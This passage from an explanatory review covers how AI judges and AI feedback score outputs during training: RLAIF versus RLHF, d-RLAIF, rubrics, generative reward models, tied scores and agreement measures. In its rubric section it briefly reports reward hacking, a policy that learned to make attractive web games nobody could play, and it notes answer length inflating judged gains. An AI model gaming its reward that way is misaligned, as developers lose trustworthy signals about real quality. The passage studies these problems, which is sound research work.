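Most of the model's improvement as a judge came before it began to score itself. Without the scoring examples, it put only 65.1% of pairs in the same order as people did. Adding the examples, which had been filtered using human rankings, raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-scoring added another three points. The wording of the scoring instructions mattered even more. With a different five-point prompt, which described levels of quality instead of adding up points, the model without scoring examples matched people on only 26.6% of pairs, well below chance, probably because it gave many answers the same score.

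It is harder to tell how much the answers improved. GPT-4 judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2, and Yuan and colleagues note that their growing length may have influenced the results. When the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, they also found that later versions did better against the starting model. The model improved little in mathematics and reasoning, and its scores on some knowledge tests fell slightly. The process also relied on other models, with Llama 2-Chat writing the new prompts and Claude 2 helping to decide when to stop each round. Yuan and colleagues call the results preliminary and expect the gains to level off with more rounds.

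*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) later analyzed repeated self-training theoretically, but with a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Its guarantees don't directly apply to written scores, which can be low even for an answer that is highly probable under the model.

### AI feedback against human feedback

None of these projects tested whether human labels for the same answers would have worked better. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). They took existing datasets in which people had chosen between pairs of answers, had a model label the same pairs, and trained one policy on each set of labels. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation and giving harmless ones.

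Most of the experiments used AI comparisons. The labelling model was PaLM 2 Large, and the policy was PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest version used in the study. For summaries, the labelling model first explained which of the two was better. The team then recorded the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token. Because the order of the summaries affected the choice, the team repeated this with the order reversed and averaged the results. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The team trained a reward model on the averaged probabilities, then used its scores to train the policy by reinforcement learning.

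People then ranked the summaries and helpful answers that different policies produced. To judge harmlessness, they marked each answer on its own as harmless or harmful, because many answers were equally safe. The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning.

| Human judgment | As judged | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
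| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful answers: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful answers: RLHF preferred to baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful answers: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless answers: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

AI and human labels gave equally good results for summaries and helpful answers, within the precision of the test. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and the extra length accounted for about half of the apparent improvement in summaries. The adjustment for length is rough, because it estimates from the judgments how people would have chosen between summaries of equal length. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of feedback led to a meaningful improvement after this adjustment.

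It is unclear why AI labels did better for harmlessness. The reward model trained on them predicted held-out human choices slightly less often (69.7%) than the one trained on human labels (72.1%). For helpful answers the gap was wider (67.8% and 76.0%), yet people liked the two policies equally, so a reward model that predicts human choices better evidently doesn't guarantee a policy that people like more. The team also used an AI judge, along with its own reading of a dozen examples, to choose which version of each policy to test, so the judge had some influence on both sides of the comparison.

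The labelling model didn't have to be large. When PaLM 2 Extra-Small labelled the summaries, people still preferred the trained policy to the baseline 68% of the time. This is surprising, because the labelling model matched human choices on only 62.7% of pairs, and for 56% of pairs it chose the same position even after the two summaries were swapped. Averaging the labels from the two orders may explain the result. When a model picks whichever summary comes second both times, the two labels largely cancel, so the pair has little influence on the reward model instead of training it on a false preference.

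### Using the score itself as the reward

In the methods described so far, developers either collected comparisons or converted scores into pairs. Lee and colleagues also tested direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF), in which the score itself is the reward. A language model receives a prompt, one answer and the instruction to rate the answer from 1 to 10. The team doesn't use the single number that the model would write. It reads off the probability of each possible score, rescales these so that they sum to 1, and takes the weighted mean:

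score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose the judge gives answer C a 10% chance of a 6, 30% of a 7, 40% of an 8 and 20% of a 9. The score is 0.6 + 2.1 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 7.7. The method then converts this score to a range from −1 to 1. If the conversion is linear, the result is 2 × (7.7 − 1) ÷ 9 − 1, or about 0.49.

The weighted mean preserves differences that a whole-number score would hide. If another answer had a 20% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of a 9, with the other probabilities unchanged, its most likely score would still be 8, but its mean would be 7.9. Reinforcement learning can use this difference, whereas two scores of 8 would give it no basis for preferring either answer. But the mean relies on the earlier assumption that the steps on the scale are equal, and the extra decimals only record the judge's probabilities in more detail, without making the judge more accurate.

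Having a language model score every new answer during training also removes the need for a reward model, which can become less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. But Yuan and colleagues consider this scoring computationally demanding compared with scoring answers in batches between rounds.

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge to save computing power. People preferred the d-RLAIF policy to the baseline 74% of the time for summaries and 66% for helpful answers. For summaries, they preferred it to the policy trained on comparisons from a judge of the same size 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length.

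The two policies differed both in the kind of judgment and in whether the judge rewarded the policy directly or through a reward model, so this doesn't show that scores are better than comparisons. A fairer test would be to train a regression reward model on the 1 to 10 scores, or to have the judge compare new answers during training. The results also don't compare d-RLAIF directly with the policy trained on human labels.

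### How well the AI labels matched people's

Lee and colleagues report that when PaLM 2 Large labeled pairs of summaries, its choices matched human choices on 78% of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues had estimated that people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same dataset, so Lee and colleagues conclude that the model performs well.

The model's 78% may not be comparable with the human range of 73% to 77%. The 78% covers only pairs on which the human rater was very confident, marking 1, 2, 8 or 9 on the nine-point scale described earlier. These pairs are probably easier than average. Lee and colleagues don't say that the human range has the same restriction. Its two ends match figures given earlier from Stiennon's paper, in which researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and the majority of three workers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. If those tests included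 close calls, people faced a harder task than the model did. The 78% is also the best result of eleven prompts tested on the same pairs, although the simplest prompt already reached 76.1%.

The result therefore doesn't show that the model agrees with people more than people agree with each other. On the conversation tasks, where the team didn't filter by confidence, the model with the best prompts matched human choices on 69.1% of pairs for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

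A small gain in agreement may still matter. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels from the prompt with 76.1% agreement and another on labels from the prompt with 78% agreement, and people preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time. However, the reward model trained on the first set of labels correctly predicted 77.9% of held-out human choices, compared with 74.2% for the reward model trained on the second. With only two policies, it is hard to know which measure to trust.

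### What an AI label cost

Cost was the strongest practical argument for AI labels. Lee and colleagues estimate that labelling one pair of summaries cost $0.06 with a model and $0.67 with a person. For the model, they used GPT-4's 2023 prices and assumed that it labelled each pair twice, once for each order of the summaries, with an 830-token prompt and a 61-token explanation each time. For people, they used Google Cloud's price of about $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words per pair.

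The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters, hiring experts and setting up the model. It also uses GPT-4's prices, although PaLM 2 produced the labels. Finally, it omits the cost of having the model read each prompt again after writing its explanation. Including this at the same prices would raise the total to about $0.11, still one-sixth the cost of using a person.

Because AI labels are cheap, developers might add them to a smaller set of human labels. Lee and colleagues tried this for summaries by training a reward model on both kinds. People preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and people had no clear preference between the two policies, so adding AI labels didn't help but didn't clearly do harm either. As alternatives, the team suggests collecting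 far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels for the improved policy's answers.

### Does the improvement come from a stronger model?

An AI label carries information from the model that wrote it, which is often much stronger than the model being trained. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that this explains most of the gains in open models at the time. Developers typically trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then used comparisons from GPT-4 to improve it. The second stage introduced both a stronger model and a different training method, so the improvement could have come from either.

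To separate the effect of AI feedback from the effect of learning from a stronger model, Sharma and colleagues trained several open models on the same prompts in different ways. One version imitated GPT-3.5's answers to every prompt. Another imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's comparisons of answers to the rest. A third imitated GPT-4's answers to every prompt. GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval.

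Training on comparisons raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 for most models. But imitating GPT-4 worked as well as training on comparisons, or better, for every model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers to imitate and the comparisons, the comparisons added little or nothing. The same pattern held with Claude in place of GPT-4. The setup should have favoured training on comparisons, because the same model, with the same instructions, labelled the training data and judged the final answers.

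A toy problem with 100 possible answers, ranked by quality, shows how this can happen. The strong model's answers are mostly around the 80th percentile, and the policy's are around the 40th. If the policy learns from comparisons between its own answers, it shifts towards the better ones, but it has hardly any excellent answers to learn from. Imitating the strong model takes it to the 80th percentile. Comparisons could work better if the policy sometimes wrote answers above the 80th percentile, since training could then make those more common.

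Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback. People find it easier to judge a good answer than to write one, so human comparisons can teach a model more than human demonstrations. A language model can write a good answer as easily as it can compare two, and often with less computation, because to compare them it must read both. Sharma and colleagues also found that some models learned little from comparisons, however good the pairs were. Llama 7B reached a win rate of 45.0% when it trained on pairs that included its own answers, and 47.6% when the pairs included answers from Mistral 7B, a stronger model. Mistral 7B reached 68.5% even when it trained on the pairs that included Llama's answers.

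The objection applies to Lee and colleagues' main results. PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the policy, and they don't report training a policy to imitate its summaries, which might have worked just as well. But the objection can't explain their d-RLAIF result for helpful answers. The judge and the starting policy in that experiment were the same model, so imitating the judge would have taught the policy nothing. People still preferred the trained version 66% of the time. The gains in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* are similar evidence, although most were measured with GPT-4 and the answers had become much longer.

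Other papers also tried weaker judges. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to compare answers. The model wrote its own answer, used it as a reference to criticise the others, and chose between them. The paper reports that policies trained on these comparisons improved on benchmarks. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trained a weak model on human-labelled data and had it label a larger set of pairs. It argues that useful feedback doesn't always require a top model. Neither paper answers Sharma's question of whether a strong judge's own answers would be more useful than its comparisons.

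Later data collection relied even more openly on differences in strength between models. Melikidze and colleagues describe a 2025 method that uses no judge. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. Developers used this approach to train the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. In Melikidze and colleagues' tests, it worked well only with DPO.

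UltraFeedback had an AI judge score four answers to every prompt, including many that hardly differed. A later alternative keeps the AI judge but has it compare only two answers per prompt, chosen because a reward model predicts a large difference in quality between them. The method matched or beat earlier ones with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

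## How do AI models score outputs during training today?

In 2025 and 2026, developers have used AI models to score outputs in several ways. The simplest is to prompt a judge model for one overall score. Developers can also have the judge mark each criterion on a list separately and add up the marks, or train it to write a critique before it gives a score. Reinforcement learning can use any of these scores as a reward. But the model being trained learns from them only if answers to the same prompt get different scores, and judges often give many of those answers the same high score.

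### One overall score from a prompted judge

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a typical set-up for problems with known solutions. A small open model, Qwen2.5 1.5B-Instruct, judges the outputs of the model being trained. The judge's prompt contains the problem, the trained model's reasoning and final answer, the correct solution and one worked example. The judge writes a one-sentence verdict, then scores the correctness of the answer and the coherence of the reasoning, each from 1 to 5. The reward uses only the correctness score, rescaled to 0–2, plus a bonus for following the required format.

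An AI judge's task is much easier when it has the correct solution, because it can check an answer without solving the problem. Some tasks, such as explaining the sky to a ten-year-old, have no single correct solution. An overall score for such an explanation has to combine accuracy, simplicity and detail, and the prompt may not specify how much each should count.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) traces much of the inconsistency in overall scores to these unstated weights. It treats the judge's score for an answer that affects several people as a weighted average of how well the answer serves each of them. Suppose an explanation is worth 9 to a child and 5 to a parent. With equal weights, it scores 7. If the child's weight drifts to 60% the next time, it scores 7.4. An explanation worth 7 to both would score 7 each time. Scores are therefore least stable for answers that serve some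 people much better than others. According to the paper, this noise affects GRPO when it is large compared with the real differences between answers in a group. Developers can estimate the noise by having the judge score the same answer several times.

### Marking criteria separately

Developers can prevent this drift by fixing the weights in advance. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, and the reward combines the marks. For the question about the sky, a developer might write three yes-or-no criteria and award the full weight for each "yes":

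| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct cause | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leaves no technical term unexplained | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Says what happens to other colours | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Answer B gives the correct cause and mentions the other colours, but doesn't explain "Rayleigh scattering", so it gets 5 + 0 + 2 = 7. This equals the group's mean, so B's advantage is zero. If the developer raised the weight of the second criterion to 4, B would fall below the mean and become less probable, while a weight of 2 would have the opposite effect. Someone still has to choose the weights, though a rubric makes them visible and stable.

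In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code. *Rubrics as Rewards* treats RLVR as a rubric with a single criterion and a weight of 1. Developers can therefore combine automatic checks and a judge's opinions in the same rubric.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that they are useful even when a program can check the final answer, because the check doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. The survey cites work that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and found that combining them worked better than either kind of reward alone.

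But adding a rubric score to an automatic check can also make training worse. For Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, a "planner" model wrote the reasoning for a problem and a second model, the executor, used it to write the solution. Training changed only the planner. An AI judge had marked thousands of examples of reasoning on five criteria, and the team trained a reward model to predict those marks. They tested several rewards on programming problems with a planner based on Qwen2.5-7B:

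| Reward for the planner | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.5% |
| Whether the program passed its tests | 52.3% |
| Half test result, half rubric score | 51.6% |
| Half test result, half rubric score × uplift | 54.9% |

Uplift is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. The plain rubric score made the result slightly worse than using tests alone, but multiplying the score by uplift improved the result. Han and colleagues explain that reasoning can look coherent and still be too vague or misleading for the executor to use. The drop with the plain score is small, but it doesn't support the idea that a rubric score always adds useful information.

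Adding up separate scores also lets an answer's strengths make up for a fatal fault. *CogEvol* (2026), a report from the company of that name and Tsinghua University, describes models that generate slides and interactive web pages for lessons. The reward for a web page weights visual quality at 0.4, content at 0.3, interactivity at 0.3 and each of two checks on smaller screens at 0.1, for a total of 1.2. An otherwise perfect page on which nothing works would lose only 0.3 ÷ 1.2 = 25% of the reward. The team therefore gives zero to any page on which every control it can test fails. It also measures interactivity with a program that operates the page in a browser, rather than with a judge, because an earlier policy had learned to make attractive games that nobody could play.

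### Writing a critique before the score

Unlike the conventional reward models described earlier, a generative reward model writes a critique first and bases its score on that. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced an influential example, DeepSeek-GRM, which has 27 billion parameters. It scores answers in four steps:

1. The judge writes principles for assessing answers to the prompt.
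2. It writes a critique of the answer based on those principles.
3. It gives a score.
4. It repeats the process several times in parallel, and the results are combined by voting.

The judge writes these principles itself, like a rubric, and they can change each time it scores an answer. The method can score one answer, a pair or a larger group. A second reward model improves on simple voting. In a comparison with models of up to 671 billion parameters, the paper reports that sampling more critiques could raise performance more than using a larger judge.

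*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, compared generative reward models with conventional ones. Both kinds learned from the same human comparisons, which recorded how strongly people preferred one answer. Both were tested on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which measure how often a model identifies the better of two answers. "English" below means general, scientific and programming questions.

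| Training data | Test | Bradley-Terry | Generative, one critique | Generative, average of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | RM-Bench | 78.5% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| | JudgeBench | 68.9% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| English | RM-Bench | 79.9% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| | JudgeBench | 73.7% | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| Multilingual | RM-Bench | 82.4% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| | JudgeBench | 69.4% | 72.3% | 76.3% |

The generative models did better in almost every case, but on RM-Bench the gains came mainly from mathematics and programming. With the multilingual data, one critique raised accuracy from 82.4% to 91.9% in mathematics and from 66.8% to 74.7% in programming, but lowered it from 86.2% to 77.2% in ordinary chat. With the other two datasets, chat accuracy fell slightly or stayed the same. Writing a critique probably helps a judge more with finding definite mistakes than with questions of taste.

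The two methods also started from different models. The Bradley-Terry models started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The team couldn't get the generative method to work with that model, so they switched to a 49-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason before answering. This switch may account for part of the improvement.

Generative models also need much more computation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues estimate that a single critique takes more than 100 times as much as a conventional score, so averaging 32 critiques takes more than 3,200 times as much. They considered this impractical for reinforcement learning, so they trained policies with their Bradley-Terry models instead. The English model raised the policy's Arena-Hard score from 62.4% to 87.0%. The multilingual model raised it only to 69.8%, even though it was more accurate on RM-Bench.

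Other developers run a judge throughout training despite the time it takes. In *CogEvol*, scoring a batch of 64 pages from the smaller model took an average of 55 seconds per training step, most of it spent on calls to the judge.

### How developers train the judge

Developers can train a judge with the same kind of reinforcement learning they use for the policy. The judge writes several critiques and verdicts for the same answers, and each receives a reward. *FairJudge* (2026) then computes the advantage with the GRPO formula given earlier.

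Suppose people preferred D to A, and a judge gets a reward of 1 for choosing D and 0 for choosing A. If it chooses D in six of eight attempts, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The six correct attempts each have an advantage of 0.58, and the two wrong ones each have −1.73. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more probable, including the critiques. But the reward depends only on the verdict, so training also reinforces a poor critique that ends with the right choice.

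*JudgePanel* (2026) trains a judge on several rewards and standardises each one before adding them up. Suppose four attempts get 1, 0, 0 and 0 for a correct verdict and 0, 1, 1 and 0 for following the required format. Adding the rewards first gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the only correct attempt ties with two wrong ones. Standardising each reward first gives totals of 0.73, 0.42, 0.42 and −1.58, so the correct attempt scores highest. The method then standardises the totals again across the whole batch.

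### From the judge's output to a number

Developers can turn a judge's probabilities for the possible scores into a single score by sampling one, taking the most likely one or computing the mean. d-RLAIF uses the mean. In the d-RLAIF example, the most likely score for answer C was 8 and the mean was 7.7. Sampled scores would also average 7.7 over many attempts, but they would vary with a standard deviation of 0.9.

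Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean with the most likely score. Four judges scored pairs of answers separately from 1 to 9, and the researchers checked whether the preferred answer got the higher score, counting a tie as half correct. Each judge did this with and without first writing a short explanation. The RewardBench results were as follows:

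| Judge | With explanation: most likely score | With explanation: mean | No explanation: most likely score | No explanation: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

The mean score was more accurate than the most likely score for every judge, with or without an explanation. Across all the study's tests, which also included judges that compared answers directly, the mean did better in 92 of 120 cases. Its main advantage is that it breaks ties. Without an explanation, the most likely scores were tied for 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's. On those pairs, the mean was right 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, so the judges' probabilities contained information that their written scores lost. A finer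 scale did not reliably reduce ties. On a scale from 1 to 99, they fell to 24% for Llama but rose to 20% for GPT-4o.

Writing an explanation first made the mean less accurate for all four judges. The explanation tends to commit the judge to one score, which removes the differences in probability that the mean relies on. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039.

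The two studies used very different judges, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the success of generative reward models. Wang, Zhang and Choi used mostly small models that wrote one brief explanation. NVIDIA's judge had learned to reason at length and then received further training on human comparisons. Averaging 32 critiques may also restore some of the lost information, because each critique can lead the judge to a different score. If the 32 scores were independent samples from the probabilities for answer C, averaging them would cut the standard deviation from 0.9 to 0.16.

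The probabilities a judge assigns to different scores may not match how people's scores vary. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to reproduce the whole distribution of human scores. If the training succeeds, a 30% probability of a 7 means that about 30% of raters would give that answer a 7.

### When every answer gets the same score

As explained earlier, a group of identical scores produces no update. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) calculates how quickly the signal disappears when answers are simply right or wrong. If each of g answers is right with probability p, and the reward is 1 or 0, the average variance within a group is

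p × (1 − p) × (g − 1) ÷ g

With eight answers, this is 0.22 when p is 50% and 0.04 when p is 95%. The chance that all eight are right or all eight are wrong is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which rises from 0.8% to 66% between those two values of p. The paper reports that at the worst point of training, 85% of groups produced no update.

A judge that gives nearly every answer full marks causes the same problem. In *CogEvol*, the first version of the judge's prompt didn't define an ordinary or a good page. The team used it to score 500 pages from a 27-billion-parameter model. For scientific correctness, 91% of the pages got 5 out of 5, and the mean was 4.88. If the scores were independent, all eight pages in a training group would get a 5 on this criterion 47% of the time.

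The team then rewrote the prompts to describe what each score meant. The share of pages with a 5 fell to 3% and the mean fell to 3.54. However, 65% still got a 4 or a 5, so about 62% got exactly 4. Many scores had dropped by one point. Even so, the chance of all eight pages getting the same score would now be only about 2%. Ties in the total reward are rarer still, because it includes several other criteria. But any criterion on which all eight pages tie doesn't affect the update.

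With the judge's new prompts, the rank correlation between its quality scores and human ratings on 128 pages rose from 0.67 to 0.74. A uniform drop in scores couldn't have caused this, so the prompts did more than make the judge stricter. Two models of very different strength generated the pages from eight prompts, so some of the correlation reflects differences between models or between those eight prompts. GRPO compares only one policy's answers to one prompt, and the correlation doesn't show how well the judge ranks those. The team also used agreement with human ratings to choose between versions of the judge's prompt, so the correlation may be lower than 0.74 on new pages.

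Narrow training prompts can make scores converge too. When *CogEvol* used descriptions of slides from a single source, all in a similar style, the eight slides in each group got similar scores. Within 200 steps, the model performed worse than the starting model. Without updates, the model would have stayed the same, so noise in the small remaining score differences probably caused the decline. Using descriptions from several sources fixed the problem.

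The team also adds a random number between -0.03 and 0.03 to each slide's advantage so that tied scores still produce a nonzero update, though this noise is unrelated to which slide is better.

A saturated judge, one that gives nearly every answer the same score, is harder to notice when the reward has other parts. One reward in *Correct Is Not Enough* was half test result and half rubric score. If the rubric score were 0.8 for all reasoning, it would add 0.4 to every reward, and subtracting the mean would remove it. The policy might still improve, but only because of the test results.

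### Having the judge compare instead

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to tell which is better. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested this with a simulated spacecraft that learns to land on a pad. Two Gemini models read 2,046 written descriptions of how landing attempts continued from various points. They scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked groups of descriptions and compared pairs. Yu measured how often their judgments matched the simulator's reward, counting ties as half correct.

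| | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each description | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Ranking a group | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Comparing two | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with tied scores | 47% | 50% |

Flash, the stronger model, ranked the descriptions more accurately than Flash-Lite but scored them less accurately. It gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, which together made up nearly half of the total. Its rankings almost never contained ties.

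Ties explain only part of the gap. When Flash gave two descriptions different scores, it put them in the right order about 61% of the time. If it had done equally well on the tied pairs, scoring would still have been about five points less accurate than ranking. All the figures are low partly because the simulator's reward includes details missing from the judges' instructions. For example, the simulator gives no landing bonus while the engines are still firing slightly, even if the craft is standing still on the pad.

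Yu used the scores that the judges wrote, not the mean of the possible scores weighted by the judges' probabilities. That mean correctly ordered about 70% of tied pairs in Wang, Zhang and Choi's study, so using it here might have reduced the advantage of comparing answers directly. They also found that the better method depends on the judge. GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when it chose between two answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately, while Llama 3.1 8B was right 74.2% of the time when choosing and 79.3% when scoring. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that a judge must be fairly capable to benefit from seeing both answers.

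Developers can also derive scalar scores from comparisons. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) needed to score each option numerically on qualities such as a film's emotional depth. They had a language model compare pairs of options and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to its choices. This consistently gave them better ratings than asking the model to rate each option directly.

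The drawback of pairwise comparison is the number of calls to the judge. Eight answers form 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Scoring each answer separately takes eight calls, and ranking the whole group takes one, or two if the judge reads the answers in two different orders.

### What the judge sees and what developers publish

Yu also trained the simulated spacecraft using an AI judge's rankings, and added a requirement that it land on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge preferred a landing on the left to one on the right in 98% of pairs. But in the first five runs, the craft crashed every time. Early in training, almost every comparison was between two crashes, and the judge couldn't tell a near-landing from a violent impact because the descriptions didn't include the craft's speed or whether its legs had touched the ground.

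After Yu added these details, the craft landed in 27% of attempts, and nearly all attempts that didn't end in a crash finished on the left. With perfect comparisons in place of the judge's, it landed 92% of the time. The experiment shows that developers should test a judge on the kind of poor output a policy produces at the start of training. It doesn't show whether rankings work better than scores in training, because Yu didn't train a version on the judge's scores.

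Developers also have to decide what to hide from the judge. In *CogEvol*, the visual judges receive screenshots and browser test records, but not the policy's own description of its work. The content judge also receives the page's source code, with the styling removed, to check that the requested controls exist. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, the judge that marked the training examples received the correct answer, but the reward model trained on its marks received only the problem and the reasoning. This was meant to stop the reward model from rewarding bad reasoning that led to a correct result.

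Published reports often leave out details that other researchers need. *CogEvol* gives the weights of its reward and the judge's size and inputs, but the team keeps the judge's prompts confidential. Outsiders therefore can't examine the wording that cut the share of top marks from 91% to 3%, or test whether it works on other tasks. NVIDIA, by contrast, released the human comparisons behind its reward models under an open licence.

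*HelpSteer3-Preference* also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, even though they had some of the strongest models. This suggests that AI judges hadn't removed those companies' need for human feedback, but it doesn't show how they combine the two.

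## Do AI scores agree with human judgments?

On many tasks, a capable AI judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That doesn't show that its scores are good enough to train on, because researchers usually measure agreement over many prompts at once, often with answers of very different quality. Reinforcement learning depends on ranking similar answers to the same prompt, and AI judges are noticeably worse at that.

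### What each measure captures

Suppose a person gives five answers the scores 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and an AI judge gives the same answers 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The judge puts the answers in the same order as the person, but it never gives the same score and is 2.8 points more generous on average. The common measures of agreement give very different results:

| Measure | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
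| Percentage agreement | Share of answers with identical scores | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Identical scores, corrected for chance | −0.09 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | The same, but with larger penalties for larger gaps | 0.42 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Size of the gaps, compared with random pairing | 0.28 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely the scores follow a straight line | 0.99 |
| Spearman correlation | How closely the two rankings match | 1.00 |

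Percentage agreement ignores chance. If 90% of answers are acceptable, a judge that calls every answer acceptable agrees with people 90% of the time without having read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each score. For the judge that accepts everything, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is zero. The correction can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study in which a judge and experts gave the same rating 80% of the time but kappa was only 0.59. Basic kappa treats a 7 against an 8 as just as bad as a 1 against a 10, while quadratic-weighted kappa penalises disagreements by the square of the gap between the scores.

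Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some items:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

For numerical scores, alpha usually measures disagreement as the squared difference between two scores. In the example, the differences are 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2, and their squares average 8.4. Two scores picked at random from all ten have an average squared difference of 11.6, so alpha is 1 − 8.4 ÷ 11.6 = 0.28. But a low alpha doesn't show whether the raters disagree about the order of the answers or only about how generous to be. If the judge's scores were all 2.8 points lower, alpha would be 0.92.

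Pearson's and Spearman's correlations have the opposite weakness, since they are unaffected by one rater scoring consistently higher than another. Pearson's is also unaffected by whether a rater uses a wide or narrow part of the scale. Spearman's uses only ranks, so it doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between scores.

Which weakness matters depends on the training method. If the five answers respond to one prompt, GRPO turns the person's scores into advantages of −1.50, −0.56, −0.09, 0.84 and 1.31, and the judge's into −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. The updates would be almost the same, even though the two raters disagreed on every score. But a developer who trains on every answer that scores at least 7 would keep two answers with the person's scores and four with the judge's.

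### Agreement within a prompt

A high correlation can also hide a judge that is always wrong about the choice that matters. Suppose a person and a judge each score two answers to two prompts:

| | Person | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, first answer | 8 | 9 |
| Prompt 1, second answer | 9 | 8 |
| Prompt 2, first answer | 2 | 3 |
| Prompt 2, second answer | 3 | 2 |

The Pearson correlation over all four answers is 0.95, because the person and the judge both gave high scores on the first prompt and low scores on the second. But within each prompt, the judge gave the higher score to the answer the person scored lower. GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so every update would make the worse answer more probable.

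Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this gap on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. Across all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores. When each prompt's average was subtracted from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores.

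Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on its 101-point scale, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time. Choosing its top-scoring answer, with ties broken at random, found the best of four answers for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for guessing.

Landesberg then tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts. "Recovery" is the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that comes from picking the answer the judge rates highest.

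| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
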